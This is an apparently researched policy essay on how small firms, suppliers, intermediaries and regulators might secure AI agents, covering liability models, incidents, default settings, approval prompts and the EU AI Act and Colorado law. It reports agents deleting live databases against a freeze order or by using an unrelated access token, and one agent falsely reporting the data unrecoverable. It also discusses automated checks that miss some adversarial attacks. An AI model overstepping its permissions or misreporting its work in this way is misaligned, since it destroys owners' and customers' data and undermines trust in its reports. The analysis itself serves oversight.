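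A recent economic model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) adds the company that built the AI. An operator, such as an architect or a doctor, chooses between a safe activity that earns nothing and a risky one that earns V. In bad conditions, the risky activity causes third parties harm H, which is greater than V. The operator can buy advice from an AI system. With probability p, the advice rests on sound information and is correct. Otherwise it is a hallucination, like the court cases that chatbots have invented for lawyers, and is right half the time by luck. The advice is therefore right with probability (1 + p)/2. The operator can pay to check the advice, which exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can spend money to raise p, but the operator cannot see how much it has spent.

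If the operator is liable for the harm, it has the right incentives to check and to choose the safe activity when it should. If the developer is liable, the operator may use the AI partly to shift the blame, but the developer has a reason to make its system more accurate. De Chiara and colleagues therefore find that making the operator liable is better only when it is crucial to get the operator to check, and that making the developer liable is better once the technology is accurate enough to do without checks.

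They also find that better technology can backfire, because operators may stop checking while checks are still worthwhile. In an invented example, a check exposes half of all hallucinations. If p is 0.8, the AI's advice is right 90% of the time, and advice that has passed a check is right about 94% of the time. If p is 0.98, the figures are 99% and 99.5%. The check takes as much effort as before but raises the chance that the advice is right by half a percentage point instead of more than four. Caution can therefore fade as agents improve, which is a problem if firms respond by giving them more dangerous work.

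The case for operator liability also depends on the operator being able to pay for the harm. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier on ordinary products, in which making users solely liable can give the best result if users can pay in full and can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. Where users cannot pay in full, making the manufacturer liable for the rest may help.

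### Three failures and the people they hurt

The share of a loss that stays with the careless firm varies widely. In one case in July 2025, most of the loss fell on the person who had chosen the agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was testing a Replit agent that writes and runs software. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, according to Fortune (2025). It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

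NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive promised a refund and an investigation. The company also began separating test databases from live ones. Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more would not have prevented what happened, but that he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage. Optimists expect firms to learn in roughly this way, although Lemkin learned more about checking the agent's claims than about preventing the deletion.

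The next incident hurt the deployer's customers. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It looked for a workaround, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held both the live database and its backups.

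The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Two days after the deletion, Crane confirmed that the lost data had been recovered (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*). The rental firms lost a Saturday's normal business, although they had not chosen the agent, stored the token or decided where to keep the backups.

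This case also weakens the argument that firms will keep an agent on minor work until it has proved itself, because a firm can be cautious only about risks it has noticed. PocketOS had kept its agent on minor work, with written rules against destructive actions, and nobody decided to trust it with the live database. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and says that nothing warned him it could also delete data. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens were available, but admits that customers could not easily tell which one to choose.

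A firm also learns from a loss only what its owner believes went wrong. Crane's post lists five changes that suppliers should make before they market this kind of agent access. The only plans of his own that it mentions are about restoring data, hiring lawyers and documenting the failure, not about how PocketOS stores tokens or tests its backups. He wrote the post before Railway had recovered the data, and may well have changed those practices later. But an owner who mainly blames a supplier may switch suppliers without changing the firm's own practices.

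The 2025 breach of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers, reached further still. Intruders got into the development platform of Drift's maker, Salesloft, between March and June and stole the tokens that connected Drift to other services, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The agent itself did not malfunction. In August the intruders used the tokens to copy records that Drift's users kept with Salesforce, a supplier of sales and customer-support software. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the intruders then searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the thefts might have affected.

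One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), which published a detailed account. On 17 August the intruders copied the text of its customer-support cases in just over three minutes. The theft exposed any passwords and access tokens that customers had pasted into their support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, though it saw no sign of misuse.

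News of the breach travelled slowly down the supply chain. Salesloft announced a security issue on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect Drift, but its notice did not mention the stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected and told its own customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft. Those customers had no contract with Salesloft and probably did not know that Drift could expose their data, so they could hardly have rewarded a more careful supplier.

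Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools. It disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, reconnected them with new credentials and stricter controls, and began replacing those credentials weekly. Optimists predict this response, but Cloudflare has security specialists who could reconstruct the attack from the remaining logs. A 30-person firm among the 700 would have struggled to find out what it had lost.

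It is also hard to tell whether the breach hurt Salesloft in the market. In March 2026 the merged company, Clari + Salesloft, announced that it would gradually close Drift and refer customers to a partner. It presented the decision as product strategy, according to Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (2026). The breach may have contributed to the decision, but the announcement alone is poor evidence that it did.

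### Counting failures

Collections of incident reports are useful for finding cases like these but not for estimating failure rates. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), researchers at the security company Cyera, gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents for *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. Using a language model and a manual review, they identified 188 cases in which an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Their categories add up to 218 cases, and they do not explain the difference. They also write that PocketOS lost some recent data permanently, whereas Railway reports that it recovered everything. The original accounts are therefore a safer source. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data protection.

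Better data collection would not fix the main problem, which is that a list of incidents shows neither how many firms run agents nor what share of failures stay private. For example, suppose 600,000 small firms and 30,000 large ones run agents, and a list has 60 failures at small firms and 30 at large ones. The list implies a failure rate of one in 10,000 for small firms and one in 1,000 for large ones. But if a large firm's failure is ten times as likely to become public, the true rates are the same.

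Halamish and Tokarev believe that many firms quietly reverse the damage or never notice it. Their count was only 27 for the eleven months to November 2025 and rises steeply after that. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, but it could also reflect more reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly complain that databases built from news reports reflect journalists' choices about what to cover. None of this evidence can show whether lagging firms have more accidents than leading adopters, or whether either group is improving.

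### The attacks of autumn 2026

Criminals may put more pressure on careless firms than accidents do. On 24 November 2026, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, which made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In these cases the attackers ran the agents, whereas at Replit and PocketOS a firm's own agent did the damage. Minimum permissions and working backups limit the damage from both.

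The NCSC saw nothing new in the weaknesses attackers were exploiting, as the title of its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, suggests. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the NCSC said good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

Optimists find this encouraging because firms already have access to the remedy, and more attacks give them more reason to use it. In the earlier example, the chance of a failure starts at 5% a year and rises with attacks. The firm that pays only for its own $100,000 loss will buy the control once that chance passes 20%, and the firm with $200,000 in assets and full liability will buy it once the chance passes 10%. Enough attacks could therefore lead even firms that care nothing about their customers' losses to buy the control.

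A pessimist would reply that if the weaknesses are old and the remedies well known, years of earlier attacks have failed to persuade many firms to act. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, complained in November of vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long". The NCSC, in its *Cyber chief* announcement, blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. The incentive calculation predicts that firms will buy cheap technology when much of the damage falls on someone else.

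The pessimist's evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the NCSC hears mostly about attacks that happened, and firms that fixed their weaknesses after an earlier scare are less likely to be among the victims. Even if most firms had learned from attacks, the reported cases would still give the impression that none had.

An attack improves a firm's practice only if the firm survives, works out how the attacker got in, and spends money on closing that route. An attack may also make the next one more likely, since a month without sales leaves the firm less money to hire a contractor to fix the problem. If the firm closes, there is one fewer careless deployer, but its replacement may be a new firm that has never been through an attack. To find out whether attacks do more to strengthen or weaken safe practice, researchers would need to compare attacked firms' controls a year later with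 those of similar firms that escaped, and to include the firms that closed.

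## The view that software suppliers can provide the safety

People who hold the third view want software suppliers to ship products with protective settings already on, known as safe defaults. A firm that learns from its own accidents improves only its own practice, but a supplier can change a setting for every customer on the same day, including firms that have just opened. If this view is right, the catering wholesaler can use its agent safely without becoming better organised, as long as the agent comes with narrow permissions and working logs.

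*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about companies that set up agents for others to use. These companies choose which uses to encourage, how much autonomy an agent has by default and which safeguards come with it, and their choices affect many other people.

### What a supplier can ship

How far this works depends on how much of the job a supplier can do without knowing the customer's business.

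| Control | What a supplier can ship | What the wholesaler still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A form to fill in | What the agent is for, and what it must never do |
| Permissions | An account that starts with no access | Which mailboxes, folders and records to open to it |
| Sandbox | An isolated place for the agent to run code | Which live systems it may reach from there |
| Approval | A prompt before the agent sends, pays or deletes | Who answers the prompt, and what they check first |
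| Spending limit | A cap that the agent cannot raise | The amount |
| Logs | A record that the agent cannot edit | Who reads it, and when |
| Reversible actions | Drafts, a recycle bin, earlier versions of files | How soon someone looks for mistakes |
| Verification | A tool that draws random samples | What counts as an error |

Most of the technical work is in the middle column, and a supplier will usually do it better than the wholesaler's contractor. The decisions in the right column need knowledge that only the firm has. For example, the software cannot detect that an agent has given a trade discount to the wrong customer, because the action is the same as giving it to the right one.

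Access to information is an example of how safety work is divided between supplier and firm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a firm connect its agent to a Google account that staff share through a chat channel. Anyone in the channel can then ask the agent to read whatever that account has access to. Anthropic therefore recommends a dedicated account, which has no access to files until the firm shares particular folders with it. But if the owner shares the whole drive to save time, warehouse staff can use the agent to find out what everyone earns.

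### Two-step login and encrypted websites

Suppliers have raised the security of careless customers before. Two-step login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. For years people had to find the setting themselves, but in 2021 Google began switching it on for people who had not asked for it. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had enrolled more than 150 million people and that break-ins to their accounts had fallen by 50%. For most of them, the extra work was a tap on their phone, as Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* describes.

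Microsoft did the same for organisations. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reports that many of Microsoft's customers had no security specialists and often no IT staff. From October 2019, Microsoft gave new customers "security defaults", which include two-step login. By May 2022 these covered more than 30 million organisations, which had 80% fewer compromises than Microsoft's customer organisations as a whole. Microsoft then prompted an administrator at each older customer that had never changed its security settings. The administrator could accept the defaults, refuse them, or postpone the decision for up to 14 days. Employees had another 14 days to register, a grace period that Microsoft removed in July 2024.

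Early in the programme, Microsoft switched the defaults on for more than 60,000 new organisations, and over 5,000 others chose them. Only a few hundred opted out, mostly to use more flexible Microsoft controls.

These are the suppliers' own figures, and neither company describes an experiment. Microsoft's comparison group includes organisations that had set up two-step login on their own, which makes the defaults look less effective than they were. On the other hand, the organisations with defaults were mostly newer, and attackers may have been less interested in them. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but the protection clearly works. A Microsoft study of accounts with suspicious activity, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), found that over 99.99% of those with two-step login stayed secure during the study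 period.

Encrypted web traffic is a closer match for the controls that need regular work. A website needs a certificate before browsers will open an encrypted connection to it. Some issuers charged $80 per site per year and required manual setup, and the owner had to remember to renew. Let's Encrypt, which the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) started in 2015, issues free certificates and lets software handle setup and renewal. ISRG (2025) reports that the encrypted share of web connections rose from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years, and to nearly 95% in the United States. In its annual letter, ISRG (2025) gives the starting point as 39% and does not claim all the credit for the increase. Large technology companies were also encrypting more of their traffic after the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

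Suppliers mostly did this for the small sites. In *No domain left behind*, Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) studied the service's first year and found that 98% of the domains with its certificates were outside the million most popular. Three companies that host websites or online shops, Shopify, OVH and the owner of WordPress.com, accounted for 47% of the domains. Shopkeepers on those platforms could get encryption without knowing what a certificate was. The certificates expire after 90 days, yet those for more than 70% of the web addresses covered were still being renewed after a year, which Aertsen and colleagues attribute largely to automation and the big hosts. A supplier can therefore take over routine work that a busy firm would forget.

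In each of these cases, nearly every customer needed the same setting. For example, every honest business wants to block logins that use stolen passwords. Let's Encrypt also checks only that an applicant controls the web address, so a fraudulent shop can have a valid certificate. Similarly, an agent's supplier can secure the connection to the wholesaler's accounts without knowing whether the invoices are right.

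### What agents do by default in late 2026

In mid-2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, ran by default in a sandbox with no network access, could write only to the folder it was working in, and needed approval to do anything more, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Those settings would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which needed a network connection, unless a programmer in a hurry had approved the request. Log export to a customer's own monitoring system was also off by default, so a firm had to know to turn it on.

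OpenAI says it adds to these defaults when it uses Codex internally. It requires the agent to stay in the sandbox, lists the internet destinations the agent may and may not reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A leading adopter can write such a list because it knows which destinations its agents need to reach.

The wholesaler is more likely to buy something like Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes three modes. In Manual, the agent asks before it acts, except when using tools the user has already approved. In Auto, an automated check reviews most actions and blocks those that look unsafe. The agent then tries another way or asks the user. In Skip, the agent acts with almost no checks. Anthropic is making Auto the default on its individual and Team plans, while Enterprise customers mostly start in Manual. The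 small firm therefore gets fewer approval requests than the large one, which is an improvement only if its staff would not have read the requests properly.

Other protections apply more widely. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* lists an isolated environment for the agent's code, scans of outside content for hidden instructions, and a prompt before the agent permanently deletes a file. The prompt does not cover deletions the agent makes by operating the user's screen directly.

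The wholesaler would notice the difference in email. Outside Auto, the agent asks by default before it sends anything from a connected Gmail account. In Auto, it can send without asking unless the check flags the message or the organisation requires approval, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. On Team and Enterprise plans, staff can't permanently waive approval for tools that change things unless the owner lifts that restriction. Whether the agent can send an invoice without anyone seeing it first therefore depends on the mode, the permission for that tool and the organisation's settings, and the owner would have to read several help pages to work this out.

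Anthropic also tells customers to switch to Manual for purchases, messages and anything else that is hard to undo, and warns that they "remain responsible for all actions". Dartmouth, an American university, passes this advice on to its users in *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, but a 30-person firm has nobody whose job is to do so.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Approval prompts depend more on the customer than any other default does, and the evidence on them is discouraging. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't show whether users catch the dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through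 each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The automated check behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding the testers to the check would have added little protection, because they caught six of the 116 commands that it let through.

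The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an owner watching the firm's bank account. The commands were also obviously dangerous, and an automated check should do well on those. In a separate exercise, the check missed 7% of attacks designed to fool it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. All this evidence comes from programming, where a command to delete a database is easier to recognize as dangerous than a wrong discount would be in another business.

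Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto may have been doing different work or had better habits.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands through automatically. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, also found that a sizeable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which lets an agent run nearly any program it can write.

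Experienced users may monitor agents differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions behind them. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

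I find that only partly reassuring. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction. They also interrupted when it was slow or doing too much. Few of the leading reasons concern safety. People who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, mostly programmers, who can recognise when an agent is going wrong in their own code. A bookkeeper may not notice when an agent is mishandling the customer database.

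Reviewers also seem to become less careful over months of use. According to the blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code found that approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points with longer use, while written comments fell by 22%. The agents may have improved over the same period, which would justify some of the change.

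People do pay attention to some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual prompts. A rejection may often mean only that the user wants something different, but it suggests they read the plan. A supplier that wants the bookkeeper to notice a false change of bank details should ask about very little else.

### Letting an intermediary run the agent

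Someone closer to the customer could make the decisions that a supplier cannot. An integrator connects an agent to a firm's systems and adapts it to the firm's work. A managed-service company also runs the agent for a fee, as many such companies already run small firms' computers. Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, argue that small firms rely so heavily on vendors, consultants and platforms that part of their ability to use AI lies outside the firm.

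*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes an integrator who maps how a process really runs, including its exceptions, and decides which records the agent may read or change. The integrator also writes a one-page charter like the wholesaler's, adding who is responsible for the agent and how to shut it down. The agent might begin by only reading and drafting, then prepare invoices for approval, and eventually handle routine cases alone while passing every exception to a person. Koch and Wellbrock advise small and medium-sized firms against starting with full autonomy. Their position paper has no field data and is mostly about integrators whom a firm hires or trains, though an outside company could do much of the same work.

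An outside company is attractive partly because its clients share the cost of expertise. If a specialist costs $100,000 a year and looks after 100 clients, each pays $1,000 (the numbers are invented). Clients also benefit from each other's experience. A firm with a 1% chance of a serious failure each year may never have one, so its staff may never learn what one looks like. An outside company with 200 such clients will see about two a year, and can fix the same weakness for its other clients before it causes failures there too.

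But Koch and Wellbrock also warn that a firm "cannot outsource the tacit knowledge" of how its invoices and customer exceptions work. Someone at the wholesaler has to tell the intermediary which customers get the trade discount, and update it when the terms change. If the firm's records are disorganized, the intermediary will connect the agent to disorganized records. An owner who cannot judge an agent's controls may not be able to judge an intermediary's either, and could choose the cheapest intermediary.

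Firms that share an intermediary are also exposed to the same mistakes. Suppose 200 firms run their own agents badly, and each has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a year. About ten will fail, at different times, and each can call a contractor. Now suppose one intermediary runs all 200 agents and has a 1% chance each year of an error that reaches every client, such as a faulty update or a stolen master password. The average falls from ten failures a year to two, but if the error happens, all 200 firms fail on the same day and need help from the same few people who know the systems. The Drift breach, in which intruders used tokens stolen from one supplier against hundreds of organisations, worked much like this. An intermediary can reduce the danger by keeping separate credentials for each client and trying updates on a few clients first, but clients will find it hard to tell whether it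 does.

### Whose interest the defaults serve

Software suppliers earn more when customers use their agents more, which gives them a reason to reduce interruptions. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly on productivity, saying that business customers' staff who use it deliver about 25% more code changes and that the agent can work for hours unattended. This incentive does not make the safety results wrong, and Anthropic has removed one reason to turn off the automated check by no longer charging customers on its smaller plans for it. But Anthropic's stated test was whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That comparison is fair for a lagging firm but sets too low a standard for a bookkeeper who telephones every supplier before changing bank details.

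Suppliers face the same problem of external costs as deployers. An agent that wipes a customer's files hurts the supplier's sales, but one that slowly misbills that customer's clients may cost the supplier nothing unless the supplier is legally liable for the loss.

Customers' impatience limits what a default can do. Fewer than one in a hundred of Microsoft's early organisations opted out of security defaults, whereas a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with approvals off. The gap is large enough to be informative, even though one figure counts organisations and the other counts sessions, and programmers are unusually willing to change settings. Two-step login interrupts people occasionally, when they sign in, but an agent that asks permission for every step interrupts them all day. Customers are most likely to keep defaults they hardly notice, such as a sandbox, an automatic backup or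 an account with no access to the bank.

Some firms may get no defaults from a supplier. Anyone can download certain AI models and run them on their own machines, and in November 2026 the chairmen of US House committees published a report on American firms' use of Chinese models. A firm that downloads a model gets whatever caution the developer trained into it, but not the protections that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as the isolated environment and the scanning for hidden instructions. The firm can add some protections itself, since OpenAI, for example, publishes the code for its automatic reviewer, but it has to know that it needs a reviewer and set one up.

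The developer also can't fix the omission later. Microsoft could switch on two-step login for customers who had ignored it for years because they were still using its service, but a developer can't reach a model file on the wholesaler's computer. Few lagging firms are likely to download a model themselves, but they may well buy a cheap product from someone who has, and its safety will then depend on how careful that seller was.

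## The view that law, insurers and customers must require it

The seller of a cheap agent has little reason to be careful if its customers never ask about safety. On the fourth view, many deployers are in the same position, so someone outside the firm has to require safe practice. A legislature can make it a legal duty, an insurer can make it a condition of cover, and a large customer can make it a condition of the contract.

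Advice alone is unlikely to move the owners who matter most here. Some correctly judge that a control isn't worth it to them, because other people would bear most of the harm. Others overrate their own firm and think the advice is meant for somebody else. Both groups may act if they would otherwise face a fine, an uninsured loss or a lost customer.

### Rules or lawsuits

Legislators could instead make firms pay for harm after it happens. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares this approach with setting safety rules in advance. Liability costs less to run, because courts act only after harm occurs, and it works better when firms know more about the risk than regulators do. Rules work better when the harm could exceed the firm's assets or when victims are unlikely to sue.

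A small firm with an AI agent often meets both of those conditions for rules. A regulator can reasonably require every agent to have a log it cannot edit and an account that somebody can switch off, but deciding which of the catering wholesaler's customers should get the trade discount takes the firm's own knowledge. The case for compulsion is therefore strongest for controls that hardly vary between firms. Suppliers can build in most of those controls, so a legislature might do better to put the duty on a few suppliers than on thousands of deployers.

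Somebody also has to enforce the rule. In the earlier example, a control cost $20,000 a year and saved the firm $5,000. An owner who thinks only about money will comply if the expected fine exceeds the remaining $15,000. If inspectors visit 1% of firms a year, the fine has to exceed $1.5 million. A firm with $200,000 in assets can pay at most that much, so inspectors would have to visit more than 7.5% of such firms every year. The rule is meant for owners who make this calculation, though many others obey the law without it.

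A large customer can create the same incentive with less administration. If a hotel chain brings the wholesaler $60,000 of profit a year, a one-in-four chance of losing the account has the same effect as that $15,000 expected fine.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few uses, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" ones such as selecting job applicants, and requires openness about others, such as chatbots. All other systems "remain unregulated", according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which cites an early estimate that they would make up 85% of AI systems. Agents have no category of their own. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the general definitions cover agents, and that officials' thinking on how to regulate them is still preliminary.

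The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what deployers of high-risk systems must do. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think normal use creates a serious risk, they must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace, and people have a right to know when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them.

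These duties resemble the wholesaler's routines for oversight and incident handling, but the article covers verification in less detail. Deployers must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the amount of checking depends largely on what the provider wrote. The article does not clearly require anything like the accounts clerk's weekly comparison of 20 invoices with the delivery notes.

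None of these duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators postponed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private firm could therefore keep using an old hiring tool for years without coming under Article 26.

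One duty does apply to ordinary deployers. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required every provider and deployer to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The omnibus softened this duty, so firms must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An earlier draft, in a Council of the EU document, would have moved the duty from firms to governments and the Commission. Legislators justified the change partly by the burden on smaller enterprises, though the recital mentions "data" on this without giving figures. A supporter of compulsion would reply that firms that find training most burdensome may have the staff who most need it.

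A wholesaler in Cork would therefore have to take some steps to train its office manager and bookkeeper. Because its agent writes to customers, the transparency rules in Article 50 also apply, though mostly to the agent's supplier. Article 26 does not apply, because answering questions about stock and drafting invoices are not high-risk uses. Data protection law would cover a leak of customers' names and addresses, whoever or whatever caused it.

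The wholesaler's duties may change if its owner, satisfied with the agent's work on invoices, asks it to rank 80 applicants for a warehouse job, which is a high-risk use. Under the AI Act, a deployer that turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose can become its provider, with much heavier duties than those in Article 26. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make the outcome depend on how the supplier describes its product. If the supplier presents the agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk from the start, so the supplier has the provider's duties and the wholesaler has only a deployer's. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's advertisements promote that use.

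If the supplier has clearly ruled out such uses, the omnibus also frees it from having to help the new provider with documents and technical access. An owner could take on a software maker's legal duties by typing one request, without a supplier obliged to help with the paperwork. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, but the rule about changing a system's purpose is in the Act itself.

### Colorado and the laws for large developers

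In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law required deployers of high-risk systems to manage risks and assess impacts, but exempted many with fewer than 50 employees from the main duties. It never took effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops the risk-management and impact-assessment duties, as the legal blog Byte Back (2026) explains. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) suggests that strong opposition to state AI regulation from industry and the Trump administration influenced the decision to replace the law. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

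The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. It excludes routine business processes such as sorting customer enquiries. A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the technology's role. That person can then ask the deployer to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The deployer must keep records for three years.

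The bill describes human review in more detail than Article 26 does. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and look at the primary evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. A bookkeeper who clicks "approve" without opening the invoice would not meet these requirements. But the review happens only after a decision has gone against someone and they have asked for it, so it corrects mistakes more than it prevents them.

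Colorado has replaced heavy duties that exempted many small firms with lighter ones. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the new duties have no exemption for small deployers. A 30-person wholesaler in Denver would have to comply if it used an agent to choose staff, but not if it used one only for invoicing.

Enforcement looks weak, and few owners who calculate their risk of a fine will worry much. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a problem before taking action. For the first year, the legislature set aside $46,190 and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

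But job applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the bill has more force in those cases. It divides fault between developer and deployer according to what each did wrong. It also cancels contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's unlawful discrimination, which protects a small firm that signs a supplier's standard terms without reading them. The protection is weaker if the firm used the product for something the developer never intended, so an owner who repurposes an invoicing agent takes on extra risk in Colorado as well as in Ireland.

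California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are better known, but they regulate large companies that develop the most advanced models and require nothing of the wholesaler.

| Rule | Starts | Does it cover the invoicing agent? | If the agent ranks job applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4: staff literacy | February 2025; softened July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 50: openness about AI | August 2026 | Yes, mostly through the supplier | Yes, if it writes to them |
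| AI Act, Article 26: deployer duties | December 2027 | No | Yes |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027, barring delay | No | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | No |

These laws mostly protect people from unfair decisions. They largely don't cover the failures that worry the wholesaler's customers, such as a wrong invoice or a payment to a fraudster. Contract, negligence and data protection law still govern those.

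### Voluntary standards

Standards fill part of this gap for firms that want guidance or need something to show a customer. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI, and it applies to firms that use AI as well as those that build it. A firm decides which parts of its business to include, writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, and assesses the risks and the effects on people. It then chooses controls, audits itself and corrects any problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify the result. The certificate covers how the firm manages AI, so it doesn't guarantee that an AI agent will get any particular invoice right. A customer also has to check that the certificate covers the part of the business where the agent is used.

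The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a free framework that does not lead to a certificate. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. In early 2026, NIST asked for public comment on how to secure AI agents and started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Part of this work covers how an agent proves its identity and which permissions it receives. Suppliers will probably use it more than the wholesaler will, but the wholesaler would benefit from an agent supplied with a proper identity of its own.

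Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, comes closer to what a deployer needs. It asks firms to assess and limit risks upfront, make particular people accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. The first step includes limiting the tools and data an agent can reach, much as the wholesaler's one-page statement of purpose and separate account do.

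In 2024 the Australian government published a voluntary standard with ten "guardrails" and consulted on making similar ones compulsory for high-risk uses. In October 2025 it moved to a shorter set of six essential practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. That December the government chose in its National AI Plan to rely on existing laws instead of the proposed compulsory guardrails. The national science agency CSIRO (2025), which helped develop the new guidance, describes it as a guide for organisations and professionals new to AI.

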